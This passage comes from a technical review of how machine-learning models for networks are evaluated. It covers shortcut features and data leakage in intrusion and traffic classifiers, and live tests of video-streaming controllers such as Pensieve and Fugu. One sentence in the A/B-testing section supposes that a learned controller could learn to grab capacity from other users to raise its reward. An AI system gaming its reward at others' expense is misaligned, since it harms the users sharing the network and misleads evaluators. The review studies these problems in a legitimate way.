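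Trustee reproduced all the model's decisions on the test data with a decision tree of three questions, each about a single byte. The first question is whether byte 49 is at most 17. Jacobs and colleagues looked up what that byte contained and found a difference in file format. The recordings of ordinary traffic included Ethernet headers, which carry the hardware addresses of the machines involved. About 90% of the VPN recordings lacked these headers, so the bytes that followed were in different positions. In those VPN files, byte 49 was the transport protocol number, either 6 or 17. In the ordinary traffic files, it was part of a laboratory computer's hardware address, usually a number above 17. Two computers had smaller numbers in that position, so the tree needed the other two questions.

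This rule has nothing to do with VPNs, and it would be useless to an operator whose equipment records all traffic in one format. To check that the model depended on such accidents, Jacobs and colleagues altered the VPN files. Changing only the three bytes in the tree left the F1 at 0.955, evidently because the model could use other clues nearby. Changing bytes 32 to 63 lowered the F1 to 0.856. When they changed the first 128 bytes, about a sixth of the input, it fell to 0.398, and the model did about as well as random guessing.

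The second case concerns Heartbleed, a flaw in widely used encryption software. An attacker sends a short message but claims it is much longer, and a vulnerable server fills the rest of its reply with whatever is in its memory. Researchers had trained random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, to recognise this and a dozen other attacks in CIC-IDS2017. Average precision and recall were above 99%.

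The pruned tree identified Heartbleed by one feature, the size of the largest packet that the server sent back, which is at least related to the attack. But when Jacobs and colleagues removed this feature, the total time between the server's packets separated the attacks almost as well. This total was very large because the people who staged the attack had kept the connection open from one message to the next. The dataset contained hardly any other Heartbleed traffic.

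Jacobs and colleagues then used the same attack program to generate 1,000 new Heartbleed attacks, closing each connection once the server had leaked data. The replies were about as large as before, but the connections were much shorter. The random forest missed all 1,000 attacks, so an attacker could evade it just by closing the connection early, even without knowing that it existed.

### How related flows inflate a score

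The VPN detector relied on an accidental pattern that affected a whole dataset. A score can also be too high because of how researchers divide the data. Data leakage occurs when information from the test set reaches the training set. This happens easily in network data because flows come in related groups.

Suppose an attacker guesses a thousand passwords on one server, producing a thousand flows of almost the same size and duration. If researchers randomly assign 70% of all flows to training, about 700 of these end up in the training set and 300 in the test set. A model that has memorised "flows of 2,100 bytes to this port are attacks" recognises all 300, for a recall of 100%. But the training and test flows come from the same attack, so this result doesn't show whether the model can detect a different one.

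Suppose the dataset contains five such campaigns, each with a different program, and the researchers hold out one whole campaign at a time for testing. The memorised sizes help only if the held-out program produces flows similar to those of another program. If that is true of two of the five campaigns, recall falls to 40%.

A random split almost never keeps a whole campaign out of the training set. When 70% of flows go to training, the chance that even a ten-flow campaign is left out entirely is 0.3¹⁰, or about six in a million.

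In *An Empirical Evaluation of Validation Practices for Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection*, Campos (2026) measured the effect on public datasets, first repeating the usual procedure on CIC-IDS2017, which has 2.8 million flows. A random forest that only had to tell attacks from harmless traffic reached an F1 of 0.997 with a random 70/30 split and 0.999 with ten-fold cross-validation, which divides the flows at random into ten parts and tests on each part once. Elmrabit and colleagues had reported the same 0.997 in 2020.

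Campos then held out whole campaigns. The table gives the best F1 any model achieved, first for telling attacks from harmless flows and then for naming the type of attack.

| Dataset | Attack or harmless | Type of attack |
|---|---|---|
| CIC-IDS2017 | 0.596 | 0.506 |
| CIC-IDS2017, corrected in 2022 | 0.949 | 0.896 |
| CIC-IDS2018 | 0.767 | 0.288 |

On the original CIC-IDS2017, the best model for telling attacks from harmless flows detected 47% of the attack flows. The model for classifying attacks by type recognised none of the infiltration flows and only 0.5% of the password-guessing flows.

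On a fourth dataset, UNSW-NB15, a random forest could still distinguish attacks from harmless flows with a balanced accuracy (the average of its recall on each class) of 99.3%. Its balanced accuracy fell to 38.2% when it had to name the type of attack, because it confused several rare types with a more common one.

Campos changed more than the split between the two rounds on CIC-IDS2017. The first round used default settings and the full training data, while the second used tuned models and left out some of the harmless training flows. The campaigns are also approximate, because the datasets do not mark them and Campos often grouped flows by day. For denial-of-service attacks, which flood or tie up a server, each campaign used a different program, so the models had to detect attacks from a program that was not in their training data. This is a harder test than holding out a second attack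 with the same program, but it is fair because attackers do change their tools.

By Campos's count, the roughly 557,000 attack flows in CIC-IDS2017 come from only 14 campaigns. The real sample size for judging how a detector would do against the next attack is therefore closer to 14 than to 557,000.

### Errors in the public datasets

The corrected version of CIC-IDS2017 uses the same raw traffic but fixes errors in how software had divided it into flows, along with many wrong labels. With whole campaigns held out, the best F1 was 0.949 on the corrected version and 0.596 on the original, so much of the fall on the original seems to come from errors in the dataset rather than from the models. The comparison slightly favours the corrected version, because Campos kept only successful attacks from it.

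An F1 of 0.949 may still be too low for practical use. About a quarter of the flows in the corrected dataset are attacks, and Campos's figures imply a false positive rate of about 0.3%. If only 1 flow in 100,000 were malicious, as in the earlier example, about 0.3% of the alarms would be genuine.

Relabelling cannot fix other flaws, because they come from the way researchers staged the traffic. In CIC-IDS2017, all the attacks came from outside the network and the harmless traffic came from inside. Each packet carries a counter, called time to live, that every router on its path lowers by one, so its value shows which side the packet came from. Jacobs and colleagues found that nPrintML, which reads the individual bits of packet headers, used this counter to separate attacks from harmless traffic. They kept removing prominent features, including the counter, and retraining the model until only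 one header field was left, and it still reached an F1 of 0.990.

Campos also noticed that the models were surprisingly good at spotting cross-site scripting in CIC-IDS2018. This attack hides malicious code in the text sent to a web page, but the dataset does not include that text, only summary figures such as sizes and times. Campos suspects that the models recognised the tool or setup that produced the attacks rather than the attacks themselves.

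Testing on a second dataset exposes some of these accidents. Campos trained models on CIC-IDS2017 and tested them on CIC-IDS2018, which contains largely the same attacks on a different network, and then did the reverse. The best F1 for separating attacks from harmless traffic was 0.776 when training on the 2017 data and 0.459 when training on the 2018 data. For one model trained on the 2017 data, 99.6% of its alarms on the 2018 data were correct, but it found only 23.5% of the attack flows.

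When the models had to name the type of attack, one that Campos had trained on the 2018 data had a balanced accuracy of 28.6% on the 2017 data. Its overall F1 was much higher, at 0.813, because that score gives more weight to common classes and most of the flows were harmless.

Apruzzese, Pajola and Conti (2022) had already argued for tests of this kind in *The Cross-evaluation of Machine Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*. They wrote that a good score on one dataset shows only that a method works on that network against the attacks in that dataset. When they added attacks recorded on other networks to the training data, detection of such attacks improved greatly across six datasets. Campos points out that their baseline test split flows at random. If they split the added attacks the same way, leakage may account for part of the improvement.

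### Classifiers for encrypted traffic

Leakage has been even more damaging to claims about encrypted traffic. The newest classifiers are trained like language models. Developers first pretrain a model on unlabelled traffic, for example by hiding some bytes and having it fill them in, then fine-tune it on labelled examples.

Zhao, Dettori and colleagues (2025), in *The Sweet Danger of Sugar*, tested five of these models on recordings of visits to 120 websites. The recordings omit the opening messages that could reveal a site's name. In the first two columns of the table, the models had to identify the site from a single packet. The test in the first column divided packets randomly between training and test data, as most earlier studies had done, while the test in the second kept all packets from a connection in the same set. In the last column, the models classified whole connections, again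 with no connection in both sets.

| Model | Single packets, random split (accuracy, %) | Single packets, connections kept together (accuracy, %) | Whole connections (accuracy, %) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ET-BERT | 97.4 | 28.0 | 55.3 |
| YaTC | 98.2 | 36.6 | 77.3 |
| NetMamba | 97.4 | 40.7 | 78.3 |
| TrafficFormer | 86.0 | 43.7 | 71.4 |
| netFound | 71.0 | 39.9 | 90.8 |

The main leak came from sequence numbers. TCP, the protocol behind most of this traffic, numbers the bytes of each connection from a random starting point. If one connection starts at 3,100,000,000, its packets all carry numbers slightly above that, and the numbers in other connections are usually far from it. A test packet numbered 3,100,002,800 might lie between two training packets from the same connection, both labelled with the same website. The model can copy the label without learning anything about the site. This is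 impossible in real use, because nobody has labelled the other packets of a new connection.

When Zhao and colleagues replaced the sequence numbers and timestamps in ET-BERT's test packets with random values, its accuracy fell from 97.4% to 19.5%. They also replaced the model's pretrained weights with random numbers and then fine-tuned it. This version scored 97.1% on the random split, almost as high as the original, so pretraining had contributed almost nothing to the published result.

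Simple models did better than most of the pretrained ones at identifying sites from single packets. Zhao and colleagues gave the simple models a few header fields chosen by networking experts, and the best reached an F1 of 82.4% when packets from the same connection were kept together. Much of that score came from IP addresses, which show whose server the user is contacting. Without them, the best F1 was 41.3%.

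The last column of the table is more encouraging. NetFound identified the website in 90.8% of whole connections under the strict split, probably because it also uses packet sizes and the time between packets. But it was the slowest model in the comparison, taking up to about 2,000 times as long as a random forest.

Keeping each connection's packets on one side of the training/test split may not be strict enough, because two connections from the same computer can share an address and many patterns produced by its software. Yu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcut in Generalization*, kept all connections started by the same computer on one side. YaTC's F1 fell from 78.3% to 23.2% on the ISCX VPN dataset, which was also used for the VPN detector, and from 99.1% to 75.2% on a dataset of malware and ordinary applications.

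Yu and colleagues also found a problem with some of the re-tests. If researchers alter a field only in the test data, the model receives input unlike anything in its training, and its score may fall for that reason alone. YaTC's F1 dropped from 99.4% to 88.4% when Yu and colleagues set the Internet addresses to zero in the test data. When they also did this in the training data and retrained the model, its F1 was 99.5%, which shows that it had used the addresses but did not need them. ET-BERT recovered only partly on the website data, from 4.3% to 35.3%, compared with 82.4% originally.

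This objection applies to the altered VPN files and to the random sequence numbers. Jacobs and colleagues did not retrain the VPN detector, so the fall to 0.398 probably overstates how much the detector depended on the header bytes. When Zhao and colleagues retrained ET-BERT without sequence numbers and timestamps, it reached 52.2% instead of 19.5%. That is still far below 97.4%, and the random split may have left other leaks in place.

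In *SoK*, Wickramasinghe, Shaghaghi and colleagues (2025) examined classifiers that read raw packets and found that most of those proposed for encrypted traffic had been trained on unencrypted traffic by mistake. Their designers had relied on datasets from before 2018, which contain a good deal of it. In 348 experiments that hid parts of the input, Wickramasinghe and colleagues also found models overfitting to values that computers choose at random for each session. Under TLS 1.3, the current standard for encrypting web traffic, a model can learn nothing from an encrypted message except its length.

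The labels can mislead too. *Beyond Measurement Metrics* examined the ISCX VPN dataset and found connection identifiers that occur in only one application, so a model could recognise the application by the identifier. <br>

*Beyond Measurement Metrics* (2026) reports that many studies remove obvious identifiers such as addresses but overlook less visible ones. A separate review, *SoK* (2026), examined which connections benchmarks include. It first tested three classifiers only on connections that showed the server's name, as public benchmarks often do. When it added the other connections from the same website visits, balanced accuracy fell by 13 to 43 percentage points.

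Researchers have begun to change their methods. *ProtoTab* (2026) keeps whole flows together when dividing the data, and *Traffic-CBM* (2026) removes fields that reveal the label before testing its own model and all the models it is compared with. Scores under such conditions can be respectable. In *When Handshakes Go Dark* (2026), the existing classifier LEXNet correctly identified 76% to 87% of samples on three newer datasets after the researchers removed the server name. Better training may also help. *Demystifying Network Foundation Models* (2025) found shared weaknesses in four pretrained models, and fixing these weaknesses raised F1 by up to 0.35.

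However, random splits remain common. *Multi-View Fusion for Encrypted C2 Detection* (2026) calls them a weakness of this whole line of research. The problem is not limited to networking. Kapoor and Narayanan found data leakage in 294 papers across 17 fields.

### How far the results reach

The editorial note in which Willinger and colleagues judged the nine models was not peer-reviewed. They also built Trustee and a data-collection platform that they recommend as part of the remedy, so they have an interest in the diagnosis. Nine models is also a very small sample. Even if it had been random, finding no credible models would be compatible with up to 28% of similar models being credible, at 95% confidence. It was not random, and Jacobs and colleagues had written that their own cases were "in no way representative" of the literature.

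The editorial is also harsher than the 2022 study it is based on. In that study, the team described only potential problems with Pensieve and with the model that identifies operating systems. The tree for the operating-system model showed that the model relied on sensible header fields. Neither model failed a test on new data in that study.

Other teams have since confirmed part of this conclusion without using Trustee. Zhao and colleagues, at the Polytechnic University of Turin, found that ET-BERT and YaTC performed poorly under stricter splits. Campos, at the University of Coimbra, showed that a high score on CIC-IDS2017 means little. The claim that many published scores are inflated is therefore well supported, but nobody has measured what share of all published models would fail under stricter tests.

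A decision tree can also misrepresent the model it imitates, as happened in both worked cases. The VPN tree had perfect fidelity on the test data, yet changing the three bytes it used had no effect on the model. The Heartbleed tree used only the size of the server's replies, which hardly changed in the new attacks. It should therefore have caught them, but the random forest it imitated missed every one. Trustee can also produce different trees on different runs. In 50 runs on the Heartbleed model without the final selection step, a few trees agreed with the others only about 80% of the time.

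Jacobs and colleagues argue that one confirmed shortcut is enough to reject a model, but that a decision tree showing no shortcuts is not enough to approve it. They also concede that a very small tree may only mean that the task is easy. The case against the Heartbleed detector therefore rests on the 1,000 attacks it missed, which would count against it even without the tree.

The most important objection for operators is that a model that fails on public data may still work on their own. Jacobs and colleagues have one result from a production network, at the University of California, Santa Barbara, where they recorded about 12 hours of traffic and labelled it with the alerts of Suricata, a rule-based detector. The nPrintML model had scored an F1 of 0.999 on CIC-IDS2017, but on the campus traffic it averaged 0.28 and missed every denial-of-service attempt. It had learned to recognise port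 scans, in which an attacker checks which services a computer offers, by the absence of a second packet, but most of the scans on campus included a second packet.

But Jacobs and colleagues tested a model trained on somebody else's data. They did not test nPrintML trained on an operator's own traffic, where some shortcuts would even be useful. Internet addresses can identify a website as long as the site keeps them, and an operator who retrains the model often enough may not care whether it works elsewhere.

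Training on local data requires labels, though, which experts have to supply. Apruzzese and colleagues cite an estimate that a company can label about 80 malware samples a day, and they consider network traffic harder to label than many other kinds of data. An operator's recordings also contain groups of related flows, so splitting them randomly into training and test sets would inflate the score there too. The operator could avoid this by running the detector in shadow mode and waiting for new attacks, but the certainty of the result would then depend on the number of attack campaigns. If the detector caught all of the first five, the operator could be 95% confident only that it would catch at least 55% of similar future campaigns.

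## Experiments on live traffic

Researchers can use recorded traffic to identify a weak classifier, but they have to test controllers on real connections because recordings don't capture how a network would respond to a controller's choices. The best public evidence from such tests concerns adaptive bitrate selection (ABR), where mistakes do little harm and researchers can try a new method without access to anyone's routers.

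### Pensieve, a controller trained in simulation

Mao, Netravali and Alizadeh (2017), in *Neural Adaptive Video Streaming with Pensieve*, used reinforcement learning to build an ABR controller. Before the player requests the next piece of video, a neural network receives six inputs:

- the speed of the last eight downloads;
- the time each of them took;
- the size of the next piece at every available quality;
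- the buffer, meaning the seconds of video that the player has downloaded but not yet shown;
- the number of pieces left;
- the quality of the last piece.

In the main tests it chose among six versions of each piece, from 0.3 to 4.3 Mbit/s, and a piece lasted about four seconds. The simplest of the three rewards that the researchers tried was:

- reward = bitrate − 4.3 × seconds stalled − change in bitrate.

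Suppose the last piece played at 2.85 Mbit/s. If the next piece plays at the same rate without a stall, the reward is 2.85. Moving up to 4.3 gives the same reward, because 1.45 is subtracted for the change, so the move helps only if the player can stay at the higher quality afterwards. If the larger download causes a one-second stall, the reward falls to −1.45. A good controller therefore has to plan several pieces ahead.

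Pensieve learned in a simulator that replayed recordings of connection speeds, called traces. For each piece of video, the simulator calculates the download time from the trace, subtracts it from the buffer and adds the length of the new piece. It can simulate 100 hours of video in 10 minutes. The traces came from American home broadband and from phones carried on buses and trains on Norway's 3G network.

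The simulator assumes that every download uses the full speed in the trace. Mao and colleagues checked this on an emulated 6 Mbit/s link and found that it held only after they changed a setting on the video server. With the usual setting, the server starts sending slowly again after each pause, so small pieces of video finish downloading before the connection reaches full speed. The researchers accepted that no simulation is perfect and argued that a wide variety of training conditions would make up for it.

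Pensieve's average reward was 12% to 25% higher than the best existing method's. The standard test set was a random 20% of the collection of traces that also supplied the training data. However, a version trained only on synthetic traces also beat the existing methods on the broadband and 3G traces, which suggested that Pensieve could generalise.

### Pensieve on unfamiliar traces

Rotman, Schapira and Tamar (2020), in *Online Safety Assurance for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tried harder combinations. They used six sets of traces: the Norwegian 3G set, a set from Belgium's 4G network and four synthetic sets in which they drew each speed at random from a statistical distribution. They trained Pensieve on one set and tested it on another, alongside a buffer-based rule. This rule uses only the buffer level to choose quality, requesting low quality when little video is left and the highest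 once the buffer is comfortably full.

Pensieve did much better than the buffer-based rule when its training and test traces came from the same set, but usually did worse, sometimes by a large margin, when they came from different sets. Rotman's *Tackling Deployability Challenges in ML-Powered Networks* reports that the version trained on the Belgian traces did worse than the rule on every unfamiliar set. On three of them, the Norwegian set and two synthetic ones, it also did worse than a program that chose the quality at random.

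The synthetic sets are a harsh test, because a real connection's speed does not usually jump to an unrelated value from one moment to the next. The Norwegian result is more worrying, since a phone can easily move between 3G and 4G. The earlier claim that Pensieve generalises depended on varied training data, and the traces from one country's 4G network may not have been varied enough, so the result does not quite contradict that claim. All of these tests used emulated connections, so distribution shift alone was enough to make Pensieve fail. Rotman and colleagues proposed falling back to the buffer-based rule in such cases.

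### The Puffer experiment

In *Learning in situ*, Yan, Ayers and colleagues (2020) tested Pensieve on real viewers of Puffer, a free website they run at Stanford University that streams live American television. Each time a viewer opens the player, Puffer picks an ABR method at random for the whole visit, without telling the viewer which one. Between January 2019 and February 2020, the site streamed 38.6 years of video to 63,508 people. The main comparison ran for about eight months of that period and covered 637,189 streams, or 13.1 years of video.

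The experiment included five methods: the buffer-based rule, Pensieve, two versions of model predictive control, and Fugu, which the Puffer team had designed. Model predictive control predicts the connection's speed from the last five downloads, then picks the best sequence of qualities for the next few pieces of video. Its robust version makes more cautious predictions. Picture quality in the table measures how closely the compressed picture resembles the original.

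| Method | Time stalled | Picture quality (dB, higher is better) | Variation in quality (dB, lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fugu | 0.13% | 16.64 | 0.74 |
| Model predictive control | 0.22% | 16.61 | 0.79 |
| Buffer-based rule | 0.19% | 16.56 | 1.11 |
| Pensieve | 0.17% | 16.26 | 1.05 |
| Robust model predictive control | 0.12% | 16.01 | 0.98 |

Pensieve delivered a worse picture than the buffer-based rule and stalled slightly less, but the difference in stalling could easily be chance. Even with at least 2.5 years of video for each method, the 95% confidence intervals for stalling ranged from ±13% to ±21% of the measured value. At ±17%, Pensieve's true figure could lie between 0.14% and 0.20%, and the buffer-based rule's between 0.16% and 0.22%.

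The intervals are so wide because stalls are rare. Only 4% of streams had any, and the stalls in 13.1 years of video add up to less than eight days. Slow connections accounted for 14% of viewing time but 83% of the stalling, so the result depends heavily on which method happens to get the worst connections. Earlier papers had claimed improvements of 3% to 25%, based on traces or on live tests lasting hours or days. Yan and colleagues estimate that even a year of video per method is too little to detect a 20% reduction in stalling.

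The comparison was somewhat unfair to Pensieve. Its reward counts bitrate, while the other methods were designed to optimize picture quality and had advance data on the quality of each version of the next piece. Puffer also allowed a buffer of only 15 seconds, compared with 60 in Pensieve's original tests. However, the Puffer team asked Pensieve's designers for advice, trained six models and used the best. Pensieve also came second to the buffer-based rule in average bitrate, which Pensieve was designed to raise. The team did not rule out that Pensieve could work well for recorded videos on familiar networks.

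Viewers whose visits used Fugu stayed 5% to 9% longer on average than other viewers. The whole difference came from people who watched for more than three hours, and the researchers could not explain it.

### Why Fugu did better

Fugu uses conventional model predictive control to choose the quality. It learns only to predict how long a piece of a given size will take to reach the viewer. For each decision:

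1. A neural network receives the sizes and delivery times of the last eight pieces, the server's measurements of the connection, and the size of a candidate piece.
2. It outputs a probability for each of 21 ranges of delivery time.
3. The planner uses these probabilities to find the sequence of five pieces with the best expected score, which rewards picture quality and penalises stalls and changes in quality.
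4. The server sends the first piece of that sequence, and Fugu plans again.

The probabilities matter because even an unlikely stall can be long enough to be worth avoiding. A viewer might have three seconds of video left when a large piece would take two seconds on average but has a 10% chance of taking eight. The expected stall is then half a second, and the planner may choose a smaller piece. When Yan and colleagues ran a version of Fugu that predicted only the most likely time, it stalled five times as much as the normal version. A version with a simple linear model in place of the neural network stalled 2.5 times as much.

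Fugu trained on the deliveries Puffer had made over the previous 14 days. Each delivery supplies its own label within seconds, so supervised learning needs no human experts or simulator. Reinforcement learning needs an environment that responds to the controller's choices. A recorded trace is a limited substitute because it does not show how the connection would have behaved if the server had sent a larger or smaller piece.

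To check whether live data made the difference, the team trained another copy of Fugu on emulated connections that replayed American broadband traces. On the live site, this copy did far worse than any other method, so Fugu clearly needed data from the live service. The team also retrained Pensieve on traces from Puffer's own viewers. This helped, but in a month-long test Pensieve still did significantly worse than Fugu and the buffer-based rule.

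The age of the training data mattered much less. The researchers retrained Fugu every day, compared it with copies last trained up to 11 months earlier, and found no benefit from daily retraining. They suspected that the old copies would eventually become outdated, and warned that a year of good results could not rule out a sudden failure if viewers arrived from an unfamiliar kind of network.

### Results beyond Puffer's viewers

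Two newer reinforcement-learning controllers, Maguro and Unagi, have since beaten Fugu on Puffer after training in simulation on traces from Puffer's viewers. Maguro's designers reported 78% less stalling than with Fugu. Pensieve's early failure therefore does not show that training in simulation cannot work, although both newer controllers had the advantage of being tested on the same service that supplied their traces.

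In *Into the Wild*, Hoffman, Dietmüller and colleagues (2025) tested Fugu, Maguro and Unagi outside Puffer. They rented servers in Zurich, Ohio, São Paulo and Mumbai and paid 11,156 people in 93 countries to watch video for just under three minutes each. As on Puffer, each session was randomly assigned an adaptive bitrate (ABR) method. Maguro stalled 3.8 times as much as Fugu, and Unagi 3.6 times as much. In São Paulo, both spent more than 3% of the time stalled. The buffer-based rule, which came last on Puffer, stalled about as little as Fugu but had worse picture quality. The version of Fugu they tested was trained on data from February 2019, so it still performed well six years later.

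The experiment collected only 510 hours of video, or about five days per method, and just 20 of those hours came from the server in Mumbai. The short sessions also give more weight to the first seconds of a stream, when the buffer is still empty. A commercial service would normally have servers closer to many viewers. Still, a nearly fourfold difference is much larger than the differences that took years of video to measure on Puffer.

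Hoffman and colleagues also suspect that Puffer's results have become too favourable over time. The share of time that Fugu's streams spent stalled fell by roughly half between February 2019 and February 2025, without any retraining. One explanation is survivorship bias, in which people with poor connections give up on the site while those with good ones return. Home and mobile connections may also have become faster. In either case, Puffer's current viewers may be a poor guide to how a controller will do on slow connections, where ABR makes the most difference.

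### Facebook's production test

Large companies can measure much smaller effects. In *Real-world Video Adaptation with Reinforcement Learning*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2019) tested a controller similar to Pensieve on Facebook's website for a week, in a comparison covering more than 30 million viewing sessions. They trained it in a simulator on more than 100,000 traces from Facebook viewers. They ran the controller through the same trace several times and compared the rewards. Only its choices differed between runs, so they could separate good decisions from luck.

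Facebook wanted both higher video quality and less stalling than its existing method gave, but no fixed reward captures that goal. The researchers therefore searched for reward weights that produced a controller better on both measures.

The neural network itself never ran in viewers' players. The researchers noticed that its decisions followed a nearly straight line, so they replaced it with a formula:

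- target size of the next piece = a × predicted speed + b × seconds in the buffer + c.

The player then chose the highest quality below the target. Engineers can read and check such a rule, so the objection to black-box models does not apply. In simulation, the change raised the average stall rate by 0.8%, and by 8.9% at the 95th percentile. When the researchers used reinforcement learning to train a linear rule directly, the rule did no better than Facebook's existing method. They conceded that other ways of tuning the numbers were more practical than reinforcement learning for a rule this simple.

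In the live test, the formula raised the average bitrate by 1.6% and reduced stalls by 0.4%. On connections slower than 0.5 Mbit/s, the bitrate rose by 5.9% and stalls fell by 2.4%. The gain in bitrate was statistically clear on every day of the week. Yan and colleagues judged that the overall change in stalls could be due to chance.

These gains are far below the 12% to 25% that Pensieve achieved in its original tests, although the two measures are not the same. Mao and colleagues pointed out that most people who watched on the website had good connections, which leaves little to improve. Engineers had also spent years adjusting Facebook's existing method, while academic papers often compare a new controller with simpler rules. But a small gain can be worth having at Facebook's scale, where the researchers estimated that even a fraction of a percent less stalling would save viewers years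 of waiting every day.

A university could hardly have measured a streaming method's performance to within ±0.4%. Confidence intervals narrow with the square root of the amount of data, so if 2.5 years of video per method gives an interval of about ±17%, an interval of ±0.4% requires some 4,500 years of video per method. Puffer, Stanford's video-streaming study, had about 60 viewers at a time in early 2020, so it would have needed about 150 years to collect that much video for two methods.

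### When the test groups share a link

In an A/B test, engineers randomly give some users a new method, leave the rest on the old one and compare the two groups. The comparison is valid only if the new method does not affect users on the old one. On a congested link it does, because both groups compete for the same capacity, so even a large experiment can give the wrong answer.

Suppose ten users share a 100 Mbit/s link that divides its capacity equally between connections. With one connection each, every user gets 10 Mbit/s. An engineer then gives five of them a new program that opens two connections. Each of the 15 connections now gets 6.7 Mbit/s, so these five users get 13.3 Mbit/s and the other five get 6.7 Mbit/s. The new program appears to double the speed. But if all ten users switch to it, each of the 20 connections gets 5 Mbit/s, and every user gets 10 Mbit/s again.

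| Users with two connections | Speed with two connections (Mbit/s) | Speed with one connection (Mbit/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 10.0 |
| 1 | 18.2 | 9.1 |
| 5 | 13.3 | 6.7 |
| 9 | 10.5 | 5.3 |
| 10 | 10.0 | – |

The apparent advantage is 100% whether one user or nine have the new program, so a larger test group would not reveal the mistake.

Spang, Hannan and colleagues (2021), in *Unbiased Experiments in Congested Networks*, give exact definitions. Let T(p) be the average result for users of the new method when a share p of all users have it, and C(p) the average for everyone else. Then:

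- the effect that an A/B test measures is T(p) − C(p);
- the total effect of switching everyone is T(1) − C(0);
- the spillover onto users of the old method is C(p) − C(0).

With five of the ten users switched, those five get 13.3 Mbit/s each and the others get 6.7, so the A/B test measures a difference of 6.7 Mbit/s (figures are rounded). The total effect is zero, because each user gets 10 Mbit/s whether everyone is switched or no one is. The spillover is −3.3 Mbit/s, because the users who aren't switched drop from 10 to 6.7. An engineer who assumes that the A/B result equals the total effect will roll out a program that doesn't raise average throughput.

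Spang and colleagues reproduced this bias in a laboratory with ten applications sharing one link. Applications using two connections always appeared twice as fast as those using one, but when all ten used two, none was faster than when all used one, and the share of data that had to be resent tripled. The bias can also make a good method look bad. Applications that spaced out their packets appeared 50% slower than the others in every mixed test, but when all ten did so, speeds were unchanged and far fewer packets needed resending.

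The team, which included Netflix employees, found the same problem on real traffic. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, Netflix limited the bitrate of its videos, which cut its traffic by 25% in many countries. Yet in an A/B test on a congested network, viewers with the limit had 5% lower speeds than those without it. To find out why, the researchers used two similar links to the same Internet provider, each carrying 100 Gbit/s. The experiment lasted five days and covered about 14 million sessions, with the limit applied to 95% of sessions on one link and 5% on the other.

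Within each link, the A/B comparison again showed speeds about 5% lower with the limit. But speeds were 12% higher on the mostly limited link than on the mostly unlimited one, because the limit had relieved congestion for everybody. Even the few viewers without the limit had speeds 16% higher on the mostly limited link. The A/B tests also indicated that the limit increased delay by 5% on one link and 12% on the other, although it had actually reduced delay by 24%.

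The bitrate limit was not a learned controller, and the links were congested every evening, which operators usually try to avoid. The bias should be much smaller where capacity is plentiful. It probably had little effect on Puffer, whose roughly 60 simultaneous streams went to viewers all over the United States and would rarely have shared a congested link. For the same reason, Puffer cannot show what would happen if everyone on a busy link used Fugu. Spang and colleagues list several published A/B tests of ABR and congestion-control methods and say that nobody knows how much the bias affected them.

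Interference is a particular problem for controllers that learn from live results. If a controller gets a higher reward whenever it takes capacity from other users, it may learn to do so, and the result would appear as an improvement in an A/B test.

### Switching the whole network back and forth

The bias disappears if nearly all the traffic on a network uses the same method at any one time. Spang and colleagues recommend doing this with a switchback experiment, in which engineers divide a test on one network into periods and randomly choose which method to use in each. A day per period is a cautious start, because the effects of one method can last into the next period. They suggest switching 90% to 99% of the traffic, so that engineers can use the few remaining users to measure the spillover.

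They checked the idea with the Netflix data, taking some days from the mostly limited link and others from the mostly unlimited link, as though there had been only one link. The results agreed with the full experiment, though with wider confidence intervals. A simple before-and-after comparison misjudged the effect on speed and two other measures, probably because it compared weekdays with a weekend.

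A switchback is riskier than an A/B test because it exposes almost everyone on the chosen network to an untested controller, while an A/B test can be limited to 1% of users. It also takes longer, because sessions in the same period may depend on each other and the analysis therefore treats each period as a single observation. An operator might sensibly start with a small A/B test to catch serious faults, then use a switchback to measure the benefit.

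A Wi-Fi trial on a campus in Nanjing, China, used a similar design. In *From Design to Deployment of Zero-touch Deep Reinforcement Learning WLANs* (2022), Iacoboaiea, Krolikowski and colleagues, all at Huawei, describe a controller they built to assign radio channels to Wi-Fi access points. Neighbouring access points on the same channel must take turns transmitting, so a good assignment reduces waiting. The controller adjusted the channels every ten minutes without human approval. The network had 30 access points and served several thousand devices on a typical day.

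The controller needed more than a million interactions to learn, which would take 19 years at one every ten minutes. The researchers therefore trained it in a simulator, where training took about eight hours. They adjusted the simulator with measurements from a real network so that it would correctly model which access points interfere with one another.

Over several months of tests on working networks, Iacoboaiea and colleagues compared this learned controller with a conventional method that chose the channels once a day from a traffic forecast, running each for a week at a time. At the same overall load, the learned controller spread traffic more evenly across the access points in Nanjing, so the busiest were less busy and the typical one was somewhat busier. They give no single figure for the improvement, and their published results describe how busy the channels were, not how fast people's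 connections became.

The learned controller could also react every ten minutes, while the conventional method could react only once a day, so a conventional method that ran more often might have done just as well. The trial is better evidence that a controller trained in simulation can run a working network for months than that learning improved the network.

### Who can run live tests

Access to a production network depends largely on where a researcher works. The Facebook and Netflix experiments both had company employees among their authors, and the Nanjing trial was entirely Huawei's. Researchers without such partners rarely have a safe way to test a model under real conditions, as Gupta and colleagues noted.

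Even companies that can experiment on their own traffic need suitable conditions. Netflix has thousands of links to other networks, but only two were similar enough and congested enough for the paired experiment. Companies also decide which results to publish, so published results may over-represent tests that went well.

The Puffer team avoided the problem by creating its own service. It advertised on Google and Reddit and paid some people to watch. The site publishes new data every week, without details such as viewers' Internet addresses, and other researchers can test their methods on the site. But Puffer is much smaller than YouTube, which Yan and colleagues understood to have more than 60 million streams playing at any time. At that rate, YouTube would collect 13.1 years of video, the amount in Puffer's main comparison, in about seven seconds.

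Paying viewers directly is cheaper still. The test with servers in four cities cost about $500, and Hoffman and colleagues plan to make their software available to others. This approach works for ABR and should also suit congestion control, but it is no use for traffic engineering, because a university can't rent control over a carrier's routes.

Researchers can run some live-traffic experiments on campus networks, which have thousands of users and staff who can talk to the researchers in person. Jacobs and colleagues used such a network to record the traffic on which the nPrintML model failed. Recording traffic is much less risky than controlling it, though, and the IT department would have to answer for any outage that an experiment caused. Campus use also follows terms and holidays, and a trial on 30 access points reveals little about a carrier's long-distance links. Running the same test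 at several universities would give better evidence, since the results from Zurich, Ohio, São Paulo and Mumbai show how much a controller's performance can vary between places.

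## Proofs and runtime safeguards for learned controllers

A live experiment tests a controller only under the conditions that occur during the experiment. In formal verification, engineers state a rule that the controller must obey, and a program called a solver searches for any input that breaks it. If the solver establishes that no such input exists, the engineers have a proof that the controller obeys the rule. If they cannot get a proof, they can add safeguards that check the controller's decisions while it runs.

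### How a solver checks a neural network

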